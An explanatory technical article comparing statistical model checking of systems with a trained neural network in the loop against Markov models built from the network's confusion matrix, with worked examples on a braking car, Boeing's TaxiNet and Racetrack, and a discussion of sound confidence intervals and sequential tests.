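# Statistical model checking with the trained neural network in the loop versus probability models of its errors

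## What does it mean to say that a system with a neural network is safe with a given probability?

Engineers use neural networks in cars, aircraft and hospitals for tasks that nobody has managed to write down as explicit rules, such as finding an obstacle in a camera image. A network learns the task from examples and gets some cases wrong, so engineers usually cannot prove that the system will never fail. They aim instead for a statistical safety claim, which is an upper limit on the probability that the whole system fails. For example, they might claim that a car hits an obstacle in fewer than one approach in 100,000.

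Engineers can support a claim like this in two main ways. They can put the trained network inside a simulation of the whole system, run the simulation many times and estimate the probability of failure from the number of runs that fail. Or they can measure how often the network errs on labelled data, write those error rates into a mathematical model as probabilities, and calculate the probability of failure from the model.

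### The closed loop

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into four parts. A sensor, such as a camera, takes a reading of the world. A neural network turns the reading into an estimate of the system's state, for example its position. A controller turns the estimate into a command. The physical dynamics, meaning how the vehicle moves, turn the command into a new state. The sensor takes its next reading in that new state, so the system is a closed loop. The sensor and the network together form the perception component.

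The randomness comes mainly from the sensor. The same position can produce many different images, depending on light, weather and camera faults, and the network's output may be correct for some of them and wrong for others. So the loop behaves randomly even if the controller and the dynamics follow fixed rules.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aeroplane near the centre-line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates from a picture how far the plane is from the line and at what angle it points. In the paper's simplified model, if the plane is on the line and points straight ahead but the network estimates that it points left, the controller turns it right. The plane is then to the right of the line and pointing right, and the next picture is taken from that position. Another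 wrong estimate can take the plane further off course, though a correct one can bring it back. A series of wrong turns can leave the plane off the taxiway or at too steep an angle, even though TaxiNet placed none of 11,108 test images in the category for those conditions.

In other systems the network, called a policy, receives the state directly and picks an action. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a policy to order platelets for a blood bank, where stock expires within about five days and demand is uncertain. An "error" is harder to define for a policy than for a perception network, since several orders may be equally good and a poor one may do no harm until days later. Greater accuracy also doesn't guarantee safety. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, reports that a language model's edit to the weights of a small policy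 network raised the share of test states where the network chose an optimal action to 98.4%, but broke the safety requirement.

### Runs and safety properties

A run is one execution of the closed loop from a starting state to an end. A safety property is a condition that must hold throughout a run, so a finite part of the run is enough to show a violation. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example, in which a car with automatic brakes approaches a stationary obstacle and must always stay more than five metres from it. Every run ends, because the car eventually stops or collides.

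The running example is a simpler version of that car. The car gets five images of an obstacle as it approaches. Its network misses the obstacle in 10% of images, and one detection is enough for the car to brake in time, so the car crashes only if the network misses all five. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one approach in 100,000. Later sections test this figure.

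Among other simplifications, the five-image car example uses the same miss rate at every distance to keep the arithmetic easy. A detector usually does better at close range. In one experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues used an artificial detector that finds the obstacle about 18% of the time at 50 metres and about 92% at 10 metres.

The probability of failure is the probability that a run violates the safety property. It means little without a time limit. Under Gross's platelet policy, stock runs out within 200 steps with a probability of 2.9%. If every further stretch of 200 steps carried the same risk, the probability over 2,000 steps would be about 25%. A time limit also lets a computer classify every run as a pass or a failure. Without one, a run that hasn't failed yet might still fail later.

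The probability also depends on the conditions of the runs. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) tests a neural driving controller in a simulator against a rule that forbids crawling for more than three steps in a row. With the same network, the controller obeyed the rule in 67.5% of runs on a straight road followed by an intersection, but in only 38.2% on a longer route with two curves and two intersections.

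A change in lighting can have a similar effect on perception. Watson and colleagues report that TaxiNet estimated the plane's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to measure a network's performance and the inputs it receives in use. Because of this shift, a failure probability calculated from bright images does not apply to dark ones.

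### Models with probabilities, and choices without them

To calculate a failure probability, one needs an explicit model of the loop. The simplest is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state is fixed and depends only on the present state. A chain for the braking car has seven states: "no detection so far" after zero, one, two, three or four images, plus "detected" and "crashed". From each of the first five, the chain moves to "detected" with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it moves to the next "no detection" state, or to "crashed" after the fifth image. The probability of no detection is therefore 0.1 after one image, 0.01 after two, and so on down to 0.00001 after five, which is the probability of a crash.

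This choice of states makes the network's errors independent from one image to the next. The states include the number of images the network has missed but not the cause, so fog that hid the obstacle in the fourth image doesn't change the modeled probability of a miss in the fifth.

The probabilities in such a model can come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network assigned each predicted class to inputs of each true class. Dividing each count by the total for its true class gives a probability. The resulting table is an error-rate abstraction that replaces the network, and usually the sensor too, so there is no need to model how a camera forms an image or how millions of network weights process it.

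Some parts of a system have no obvious probability. For example, nobody may know how often drivers switch the system on at high speed. Modellers represent this with nondeterminism, a choice with no probability attached, so the analysis must consider every way of making it. A model with both chance and such choices is called a Markov decision process. In PRISM, a widely used program for analysing these models, the choices can represent decisions to be optimised or an environment whose behaviour is unknown. Suppose a car fails in 1% of runs at low speed and 5% at high speed, and the model leaves the choice of speed open. The probability of failure then ranges from 1% to 5%, and a safety claim has to use the 5%.

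If a trained policy makes all the open choices in a model, no nondeterminism remains and the model becomes an ordinary Markov chain. The policy cannot resolve choices determined by the weather or another driver, so those remain nondeterministic.

The error rates may also be uncertain, since they are estimated from limited data. An interval model therefore gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. If the model also includes nondeterminism, it is called an interval Markov decision process (IMDP). If the braking car's miss rate is between 8% and 12%, and misses are still independent, the crash probability is between about 0.000003 and 0.000025. The upper figure is more than seven times the lower one because the crash probability is the miss rate raised to the fifth power.

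A model or bound is conservative if it never makes the system look safer than it is, within its stated confidence. For the braking car, 0.000025 is conservative if the range for the miss rate is right and the misses are independent.

### Sampling runs and solving a model

Once engineers have a system that they can run, or a model of one, they can get at the failure probability in two ways.

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability numerically from the states and transition probabilities of an explicit model, as in the seven-state chain above. Programs such as PRISM and Storm do the same for far larger models. The result has a small numerical error but no sampling error, because the calculation uses the whole model.

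Statistical model checking (SMC) estimates the probability by sampling runs, so its answer is never certain. The estimate is the fraction of sampled runs that satisfy the property. Legay and Delahaye (2010) point out in *Statistical Model Checking* that the method requires only an executable system, so it also works on black boxes and on systems with infinitely many states.

A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. Pomalapally and colleagues based the figure of 67.5% on 1,000 simulated runs, for which a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64.6% to 70.4%. The 95% means that if someone repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) calls this type of guarantee "probably approximately correct", where "approximately"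 refers to the width of the interval and "probably" to the confidence level.

So a statistical safety claim often contains two probabilities. In "With 95% confidence, the car crashes in at most 0.1% of approaches", the 0.1% limits how often the car crashes, and the 95% describes how far to trust that limit, not how often the car is safe. The number of runs needed for an estimate depends on both.

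Sampling is poorly suited to nondeterminism, because it is unclear how to draw a random run when some choices have no probabilities. According to PRISM's manual page *Statistical Model Checking*, the program makes such choices uniformly at random and displays a warning. In the two-speed example, this would give an estimate near 3%, well below the 5% that a safety claim needs.

In *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking*, Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared numerical computation with sampling on the same Markov models, none of which contained a neural network. Greater accuracy took almost no extra computation with the numerical method but much more with sampling. Sampling needed much less memory and scaled better to large numbers of states. They concluded that sampling suits quick checks on early designs, while numerical computation suits cases where accuracy matters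 most.

### Two separate choices

Finding the probability that the system is safe involves two separate choices. The first is whether the trained network runs at every step, which is what "network in the loop" means, or is replaced by probabilities of its errors. The second is whether to estimate the safety probability from sampled runs or calculate it from the whole model. All four combinations of these choices exist.

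Pomalapally and colleagues ran a real network and sampled the result. Deep statistical model checking, described in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023), does the same. The trained network picks every action while a computer samples runs from a formal model of the task, such as a simplified car race.

Gross's work on platelets uses a real network and computes the probability of a stockout. The tool, COOL-MC, starts in the initial state, runs the network to get its order, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Storm then computes the probability from the resulting Markov chain. This works because a few numbers describe the blood bank completely. Camera images as input would create far too many possible cases to go through.

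For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities and computed the result with PRISM.

An error-rate abstraction can also be sampled, which in PRISM takes little more than choosing "Simulate" instead of "Verify" for the same model. Driving researchers similarly use perception error models, which generate realistic mistakes in place of a detector. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) mentions earlier work that used them to estimate how often an automated emergency braking system fails. *EMPERROR* (2024) presents one that searches for plausible mistakes likely to cause problems for the software that plans a car's route.

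| | Result sampled from runs | Result computed from the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network runs at every step | Neural driving controller in a simulator (Pomalapally and colleagues) | Platelet orders (Gross) |
| Probabilities replace the network | Perception error models in driving simulations | TaxiNet (Păsăreanu and colleagues) |

Comparing statistical model checking with the network in the loop to probability models of its errors mostly means comparing the top left of this table with the bottom right. When two such analyses disagree, it helps to know which of the two choices is responsible. More runs reduce sampling error, but they don't correct an error in the table of probabilities, and neither does solving the model instead of sampling it. A computer could simulate the five-image car a billion times, giving each image an independent 10% chance of a miss, and get a result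 very close to 0.00001. That would confirm the multiplication but provide no new evidence about how often the real network misses five images in a row.

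## How does statistical model checking work with the trained network in the loop?

When the trained network is in the loop, statistical model checking treats each simulated run as a trial that either passes or fails. Engineers need a simulator of everything around the network, a rule for choosing the conditions of each run, and a safety property that a program can check. They don't have to analyse the network's weights or know how often it errs.

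### The procedure

For the braking car, the procedure has five steps:

1. The computer draws the starting conditions at random from a distribution that the engineers have chosen. These might include the car's speed, the position of the obstacle, the weather and the time of day.
2. It simulates the loop one step at a time. It produces a camera image for the car's current position, runs the trained network on that image, passes the network's output to the controller, and uses the controller's command to work out the next position.
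3. A checking program follows the states of the run and tests whether the car always stays more than five metres from the obstacle.
4. The run ends when the car stops, collides or reaches a time limit, and the computer records a pass or a failure.
5. The computer repeats all this with newly drawn conditions until it has completed the planned number of runs. It then reports the fraction that failed, with a confidence interval.

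Barbier, Quilbeuf and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking based Validation*, set out a similar procedure as a series of engineering tasks and applied it to the perception and decision-making systems of an autonomous vehicle at a road intersection. They generated the runs in the driving simulator CARLA, randomizing starting positions, speeds, and whether the other vehicle was a car or a motorcycle. An engineer translated the criteria for success into a formal logic with time limits, so that a program could check them on every run.

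Whether a network passes depends on which property is checked. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) tests a network that has to cross a grid while avoiding moving obstacles. Its estimated collision probability was zero, so it would pass a test of collisions alone. But it reached the goal in only 49% of runs, because it often stood still until time ran out.

The network must also stay fixed during the runs. While a policy is still learning, its weights change and it makes some random moves to explore. Gros and colleagues found that scores recorded during training mostly fell outside the 95% confidence intervals of scores from separate test runs.

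### How many runs are enough?

Engineers estimate the true probability of failure, p, by the fraction of failures in n runs, p̂. They choose in advance the largest error they will accept in the estimate, ε, and the chance they will accept of a larger error, δ. For example, an estimate that is within one percentage point of p with 95% confidence has ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is too high by ε or more:

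P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The same limit applies to estimates that are too low, so the chance of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Engineers want this to be no larger than δ. Solving 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ for n gives the number of runs:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is ln(40), or about 3.689, and the denominator is 0.0002. The result is 18,444.4, so the engineers need 18,445 runs.

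Increasing precision requires many more runs than increasing confidence. Halving ε to 0.005 increases the number of runs to 73,778, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases it to only 26,492.

To prove the inequality, let each run score 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes. If the estimate is too high by at least ε, the total score over n runs exceeds its expected value by at least nε. Let t be any positive number, and consider e raised to the power of t times the excess. This quantity is always positive, and a positive quantity can only rarely be much larger than its average, so the chance that it reaches e^(tnε) is at most its average divided by e^(tnε). Because the runs are independent, this average is a product of n factors, one for each run. Each factor is at most e^(t²/8) because each score lies between 0 and 1. The chance is therefore at most e^(nt²/8 − tnε), which is smallest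 at t = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The proof uses only the independence of the runs and the range of the scores, so the number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the network.

### Exact intervals

Hoeffding's inequality works for any score between 0 and 1, so it requires more runs than necessary when each result can only be pass or fail. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, instead uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures in n independent runs.

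Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs fail. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 1.83%, the failure probability at which 10 or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is about 0.48%, the failure probability at which 10 or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. The two chances of 2.5% add up to δ = 0.05. For the same runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points, so its interval runs from 0% to 5.3%.

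Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) proved in *What Are the Odds?* that the Clopper-Pearson interval is widest when half the runs fail. Budde and colleagues calculate in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that even then, 9,701 runs are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a little over half the 18,445 required by the Hoeffding bound. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval for estimating probabilities and advise against the Hoeffding bound, although many tools use it.

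The saving is larger when failures are uncommon. But engineers don't know the failure probability before they start, so to guarantee the interval's width they have to plan for the worst case. They can reduce the number of runs this requires by working in two stages. They use part of δ on a first batch of runs to get a rough range for the failure probability, then plan the second batch for the worst case within that range. If they used half of δ on the first batch and found that the failure probability was below 5%, about 2,500 further runs would be enough instead of 9,701.

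### Intervals that promise too much

A method is sound if its 95% intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever the true value is. The fraction of intervals that contain the true value is the method's coverage. Several common methods reach 95% coverage only on average over all possible failure probabilities, so their coverage is higher for some probabilities and lower for others. Meggendorfer and colleagues list the textbook (Wald), Wilson score, Agresti-Coull, arcsine and logit intervals among the methods whose coverage can fall below 95%.

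The textbook interval does especially badly when failures are rare. It adds a margin on each side of the estimate in proportion to how much the results vary. Suppose one run in 1,000 fails on average and engineers carry out 500 runs. There is a 61% chance that none fails. In that case the results don't vary, the margin is zero, and the "95% interval" is the single value 0%. So the interval misses the true failure rate at least 61% of the time.

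Budde and colleagues measured this kind of effect in a small model where a large reward occurs very rarely. With 500 runs, the textbook 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time.

The earlier example of 10 failures in 1,000 runs shows why the textbook interval is tempting:

| Method | 95% interval for 10 failures in 1,000 runs | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 0.4% to 1.6% | No |
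| Clopper-Pearson | 0.5% to 1.8% | Yes |
| Hoeffding | 0% to 5.3% | Yes |

The textbook interval is the narrowest of the three and has the lowest upper end, which is the figure a safety claim relies on.

Meggendorfer and colleagues classed a corrected version of the Wilson interval as sound. Budde and colleagues, including all three of those researchers, later classed it as unsound because its coverage falls below the stated confidence level when that level is high and the probability is close to 0 or 1. Safety tests often combine a high confidence level with a failure probability close to 0, so the Clopper-Pearson interval is the better choice for them.

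Unsound methods are also common in software. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods in existing tools. Of eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method, and three of those used the inefficient Hoeffding bound. Of ten tools that can set the number of runs automatically, only two used a sound method. PRISM's defaults were unsound in both settings. The researchers then added sound methods to their own tool, modes, which is part of the Modest Toolset.

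Some properties produce a number for each run, such as the car's smallest distance from the obstacle, instead of a pass or a failure. If engineers know the number's lowest and highest possible values, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality for a fixed number of runs. It bounds the whole distribution of results at once, and its interval for the average is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) extends statistical model checking from averages to quantiles and to a measure of how bad the worst cases are.

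### Stopping early

Checking the interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough can make even a sound method unsound, because the interval's width depends on the results. The Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower when few runs have failed, so an engineer who waits for a narrow interval is more likely to stop when, by chance, the sample contains too few failures.

Budde and colleagues tested a common procedure that keeps sampling until a textbook confidence interval is narrow enough. Its coverage was meant to be 95%, but on 16 of 44 benchmark problems the shortfall was statistically significant, and on one of those coverage was only 72%. These problems involved average rewards, though their calculations show that the same kind of procedure can also fail for probabilities.

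*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related mistake in research on models with unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms for these models collect samples, calculate a range for the answer, and collect more samples if the range is too wide. Most of them use the full δ for each calculation, as though there would be only one. The paper compares this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right, and concludes that it invalidates the correctness proofs of six earlier works.

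Engineers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance how often they will look and dividing δ between the looks. If they plan to look five times, they can use 99% intervals each time, and the chance that any of the five is wrong is at most 5%. A confidence sequence is more efficient. It gives an interval after every sample and guarantees, with the stated confidence, that all the intervals contain the true value, so the engineers can stop whenever they like. In tests by Kueffner and colleagues, a tool that uses confidence sequences needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method. Those tests involved learning the probabilities in a model, so the saving may differ for a plain pass-or-fail estimate.

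### Wald's sequential test

Sometimes engineers only need to know whether the failure probability is above or below a limit, and they can use a confidence interval to decide. Reijsbergen, De Boer and colleagues explain in *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* that the conclusion depends on whether the limit lies above or below the interval. If the limit lies inside the interval, the result is inconclusive.

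The sequential probability ratio test, developed by Abraham Wald in the 1940s, often answers the same question with fewer runs. The engineers can look at the results after every run, because the test's error rates already account for this. The test is unrelated to the unsound Wald interval, which is also named after him.

Suppose the limit on the failure probability is 1%. The engineers choose a region around it in which they will accept either answer, for example from 0.5% to 1.5%. The computer divides the likelihood of the results so far if the failure probability were 1.5% by their likelihood if it were 0.5%. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 3, because a failure is three times as likely at 1.5% as at 0.5%. Each pass multiplies it by 0.985/0.995, or about 0.99.

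The ratio starts at 1, and the test stops when the ratio reaches an upper or lower limit. *Sequential Acceptance Testing* gives Wald's limits, which depend only on the two error rates that the engineers choose in advance. If they accept a 5% chance of calling a safe system unsafe and a 5% chance of calling an unsafe system safe, the test stops with "unsafe" when the ratio reaches 19 and with "safe" when it falls to 1/19.

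If no run fails, the test ends with "safe" after 292 runs. Each failure adds about 109 runs to that number. If the third failure comes by run 30, the test stops with "unsafe".

A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need a little over 1,000 runs. By Wald's formulas, the sequential test needs about 580 runs on average if the true failure probability is 0.5%, and about 410 if it is 1.5%. The average rises to as much as about 780 when the true probability is between these values, and an individual sequential test can take longer than the fixed-length one.

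Wald's test suits a yes-or-no question, especially when the true failure probability is far from the limit. It doesn't provide an estimate with a confidence interval, so engineers who want to report the failure probability should set the number of runs in advance and use a Clopper-Pearson interval.

### Deep Statistical Model Checking

Statistical model checking of trained networks goes back to *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020) by Timo Gros and co-authors, who published an extended study in 2022. The trained network selects every action in a formal model of the task, which turns the model into a Markov chain that a computer can sample.

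The researchers tested the method on Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game. A car starts at rest on a grid and has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the network either changes the car's velocity by one unit in any of eight directions or leaves it unchanged. To imitate a slippery road, the researchers made the chosen change fail with a probability of 20%, in which case the car keeps its current velocity.

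The network was small, with two hidden layers of 64 units each. It received 15 numbers, including the car's position and velocity and the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions. It learned by trial and error, with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for crashing.

For every cell of the map, the researchers started the car there at rest and estimated the probability that it eventually crashes and the probability that it reaches the goal without crashing. They set ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and allowed up to 10,000 steps per run. They coloured each cell according to the result to show where the network was dangerous.

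The crash probability was mostly below 10% on the smallest of three tracks but above 50% over large areas of the other two. It generally rose with distance from the goal line, with exceptions such as a bend near the goal on the smallest track, where crashes were relatively frequent.

A high crash probability could be caused by the network or by the slippery road. The researchers had a complete model of the task, so they could separate the two causes by using probabilistic model checking to calculate the best result any policy could achieve, then comparing the network with it. In one test they raised the chance that an action fails from 20% to 50%. The network then matched the best possible policy only near the goal line and did much worse elsewhere, so the road was not the only cause of its failures.

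The method also exposed problems that did not show up in the training scores. On one track, a network's average score rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 practice games, but its chance of reaching the goal fell below 25% in an area near the start. On a ring-shaped track, a network that always began its practice games on the starting line learned only one of the two routes to the goal and never used the top part of the track.

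The number of runs the tool needed depended mostly on how varied the results were. Poorly trained networks crashed nearly every time and well-trained ones nearly always reached the goal, so both needed fewer runs than networks in between. The size of the task mattered much less. The number of runs per cell hardly rose as the researchers enlarged a track to almost 150 million states.

Racetrack leaves out perception, because the network receives the car's exact position and speed. The researchers left networks that take images as input for future work. To apply the method to the braking car, engineers would also have to simulate the camera.

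### Tools that followed

The original method is implemented in modes, a statistical model checker. A later toolbox, MoGym, lets developers train a policy and check it with this method on the same formal model. Other work uses the checking results during training to improve the policy.

Mazouni and colleagues point out in their review that Deep Statistical Model Checking needs a formal model of the task that a computer can execute. Most simulators in AI research are ordinary programs with no such model, but many share a standard interface, Gymnasium, through which a network receives observations and returns actions.

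PyDSMC, a Python package, works with any simulator that has this interface. Users write a short function that decides whether a run satisfies the property, and choose either a target precision or a limit on time or runs. The package then selects a statistical method and carries out the runs. Gros and colleagues tried it on eight benchmarks, including one derived from Racetrack that uses randomly generated tracks. On that benchmark, the network reached the goal in 84% of runs and crashed into a wall in 8%. The developers released version 0.3.9 in July 2026, according to PyPI's *PyDSMC* page.

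PyDSMC uses unsound methods by default because they are standard and need fewer runs. Gros and colleagues say that sound methods are arguably the right choice for safety-critical uses, but users have to turn them on. The example crash-probability test on the PyPI page leaves them off.

In one benchmark, a simulated running robot ended 0.9% of its runs with a negative score, and PyDSMC gave a 95% interval from 0.49% to 1.31%. Those figures correspond to 18 negative scores in 2,000 runs, for which the Clopper-Pearson interval is about 0.53% to 1.42%. The difference is small here, but PyDSMC's unsound interval again has the lower upper bound.

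### What the guarantee covers

If engineers follow the procedure with a sound method, they can claim with 95% confidence that the probability of a run violating the property lies in the reported interval. The claim applies to this trained network, this controller and this distribution of simulated runs.

The claim holds whatever the network's size or inner workings, and however its errors are related within a run. If fog makes the braking car's network miss all five images in a row, the simulated car crashes and the computer counts one failure. The method only requires separate runs to be independent, with conditions drawn from the same distribution.

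If engineers retrain the network or adjust the controller, the old runs no longer support a claim about the new system. The same is true if the conditions change. Suppose the car fails in 0.1% of approaches in clear weather and 5% in fog. The overall failure probability is about 0.2% if 2% of the simulated approaches are foggy, and about 1.1% if 20% are. Each figure is correct for its own mix of weather, but engineers can't learn from extra runs which mix the car will meet on the road. The claim also depends on how realistic the simulator is and whether the engineers have assigned a probability to every choice in it.

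When several estimates must all be right at a given confidence, δ has to be divided among them. The coloured maps for Racetrack contain a separate estimate for every cell. On a map with 500 cells, 95% confidence for each cell would allow about 25 of the intervals to be wrong. If engineers want 95% confidence that every interval is right, they can divide δ by 500, which raises the number of runs per cell from 18,445 to 49,518 under Hoeffding's formula.

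A similar problem arises when developers test many versions of a network and keep the best one. That version's good result is probably partly due to luck, so its interval is likely to be too optimistic. To get a valid interval, the developers should test the chosen version again on new runs.

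## How are measured error rates turned into a model of the whole system?

Engineers can test the network once on labelled images and then use a table of its errors instead of running the network in every simulation. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) showed how to build a Markov chain of a whole system from a confusion matrix, which developers usually compute anyway. Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the same idea to TaxiNet and published enough of their counts and code for a reader to redo part of the calculation by hand.

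### From labelled images to a table

On average, TaxiNet's estimates are wrong by about 1.2 metres for the plane's offset from the centre-line and 7.9 degrees for its heading.

A computer can solve a Markov chain state by state only if the chain has a finite number of states, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the offset and the heading into classes. Five offset classes, each 3.2 metres wide, run from far left to far right and cover eight metres on either side of the line. Three heading classes (left, straight and right), each about 23 degrees wide, cover 35 degrees on either side of straight ahead. Anything beyond these limits is a violation, because the plane has either left the taxiway or turned too far.

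The model counts an error only when the network's estimate falls in a different class from the true offset. With a class boundary at 1.6 metres, an estimate of 1.7 metres for a true offset of 1.5 metres is an error, but an estimate of 1.5 metres to the right for a true offset of 1.5 metres to the left is not, because both are in the centre class.

Boeing supplied 11,108 images for which the plane's true position was known. The researchers ran TaxiNet on all of them and counted how often each true class received each estimate. These are the counts for heading:

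| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 (0%) |
| Straight | 7,035 | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Right | 1,972 | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages, each a count divided by the total for its row, are the probabilities that go into the model.

TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 69.99% of images and the offset in 62.39%. The model doesn't use these overall accuracies because they depend on the mix of images, and the plane points straight in 63% of these images. Dividing each row by its own total removes the effect of that mix. How often the plane points left, straight or right then depends on how it moves in the model.

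### Joining the table to the controller and the plane

The model also needs the controller and the plane's movements, which both follow fixed rules. The controller looks only at the two estimated classes:

| Estimated offset | Estimated heading left | Estimated heading straight | Estimated heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or far left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
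| Right or far right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

The plane's movements also follow simple rules. If the plane points straight and turns right, it moves one offset class to the right and ends up pointing right. If it points right and turns left, it straightens out in the same offset class. If it points right and doesn't turn, it moves one more class to the right. If it points right and turns right again, it exceeds the 35-degree heading limit. The same rules apply on the left, with the directions reversed.

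To get the probability of moving from one state to another, the model adds up the probabilities of all the estimates that would cause that move:

P(s → s′) = sum of P(estimate y, given s) over every y that makes the controller take the plane from s to s′

This gives a Markov chain, which Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote in PRISM's modelling language. For each step of the plane, their code chooses an offset estimate at random from the table, then chooses a heading estimate, looks up the controller's action, and updates the position.

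PRISM then computes the probability of a violation. For a limited number of steps, the calculation can work backwards. Let f_k(s) be the probability of a violation within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already a violation. For every other state, f_0(s) is 0, and

f_k(s) = sum of P(s → s′) × f_(k−1)(s′) over all next states s′

A few steps are enough for TaxiNet because the controller only steers the plane from one waypoint to the next. A separate planning layer sets the waypoints along the taxiway.

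### Two steps by hand

Suppose the plane starts on the centre-line and points straight ahead. The heading table gives the probability of each heading estimate. For a plane on the centre-line, TaxiNet estimates the offset as centre with probability 0.842, right with probability 0.148 and left with probability 0.010.

The controller goes straight if both estimates are correct, which has a probability of 0.842 × 0.675 = 0.568. It also goes straight if two errors cancel out. An offset estimate of "right" with a heading estimate of "left" adds 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.045, and the opposite pair adds 0.0002, for a total of 0.614.

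The controller turns right if it gets an offset of "centre" and a heading of "left", which has a probability of 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. It also turns right if it gets an offset of "left" with a heading of "left" or "straight", which adds 0.010 for a total of 0.266. The probability of a left turn is 0.121, so there is a 39% chance that the first image makes a correctly placed plane turn.

From this start, the plane violates the heading limit only after two turns in the same direction. After a right turn, the plane is to the right of the line and points right. TaxiNet then estimates the offset as centre with probability 0.339 and the heading as left with probability 0.107. If both errors occur, the controller turns right again, which has a probability of 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.0362. Rare cases in which TaxiNet estimates that the plane is left of the line add 0.0006, so the total probability of a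 second right turn is 0.0368.

The probability of two right turns in a row is therefore 0.266 × 0.0368 = 0.0098. Two left turns in a row have a probability of only 0.000008, because TaxiNet recognises a left heading much more reliably. The chance of a heading violation within two steps is about 0.0098, or roughly one in 100.

The same calculation gives a probability of about 0.017 for a heading violation within three steps. Leaving the taxiway takes at least three steps from this start, and the probability of leaving within three is about 0.0091.

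### What the calculation assumes

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images of each class are independent random draws from the images the plane would meet in that class, and that the distribution does not shift over time. They describe relaxing these assumptions as challenging but important future work. Watson and colleagues later relaxed the second assumption by measuring a separate table for each environment condition.

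The model also simplifies by drawing the offset and heading estimates independently. In the hand calculation, the second right turn mostly requires both estimates to be wrong in the same image, and the model multiplies 0.339 by 0.107 to get the chance of that. If something like glare caused both errors, they could occur together more often. At the extreme, if every image with the heading error also had the offset error, the probability of the second turn would be about 0.107, and the chance of a heading violation within two steps would rise from 0.0098 to about 0.028. If the two errors never occurred together, the chance of a violation would be close to zero.

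Engineers can avoid this simplification by counting errors for each combination of offset and heading. With 15 combinations, the table would have 225 entries instead of 34, so each entry would be based on fewer images. Even in the smaller tables, the percentages are estimates from limited data and need a margin of error. For example, the model gives a left heading zero probability of being read as "right" only because that error didn't occur in 2,101 images.

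The model also treats all positions within a class alike and ignores the plane's speed. It draws each image's error at random, independently of the previous image's error.

Because the model is so simplified, the exact probability matters less than how it responds to changes. Păsăreanu and colleagues call their analysis "average-case" and report that Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact numbers. Boeing began to retrain TaxiNet in response to the confusion matrices.

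### Which errors cause the failures?

If engineers ran TaxiNet in a simulator 10,000 times and saw 98 heading violations, they would know how often the system fails but not which errors to fix first. They could look through the failed runs for a pattern, but they would need an improved network to find out how much a particular improvement would help. With the probability model, they can change an entry in the table and recalculate.

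About 98% of the heading violations within two steps come from one sequence, in which the plane turns right and TaxiNet then reads its right heading as left while placing it on the centre-line. TaxiNet made that heading error on only 211 of the 11,108 images. It much more often read a straight heading as left, on 2,139 images, and this error causes most of the unnecessary right turns in the first step.

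Here is what happens if TaxiNet classifies either group of images correctly and nothing else changes:

| Change | Heading accuracy | Heading violation within two steps | Off the taxiway within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 0.0098 | 0.0091 |
| 211 right headings no longer read as left | 71.9% | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 2,139 straight headings no longer read as left | 89.3% | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

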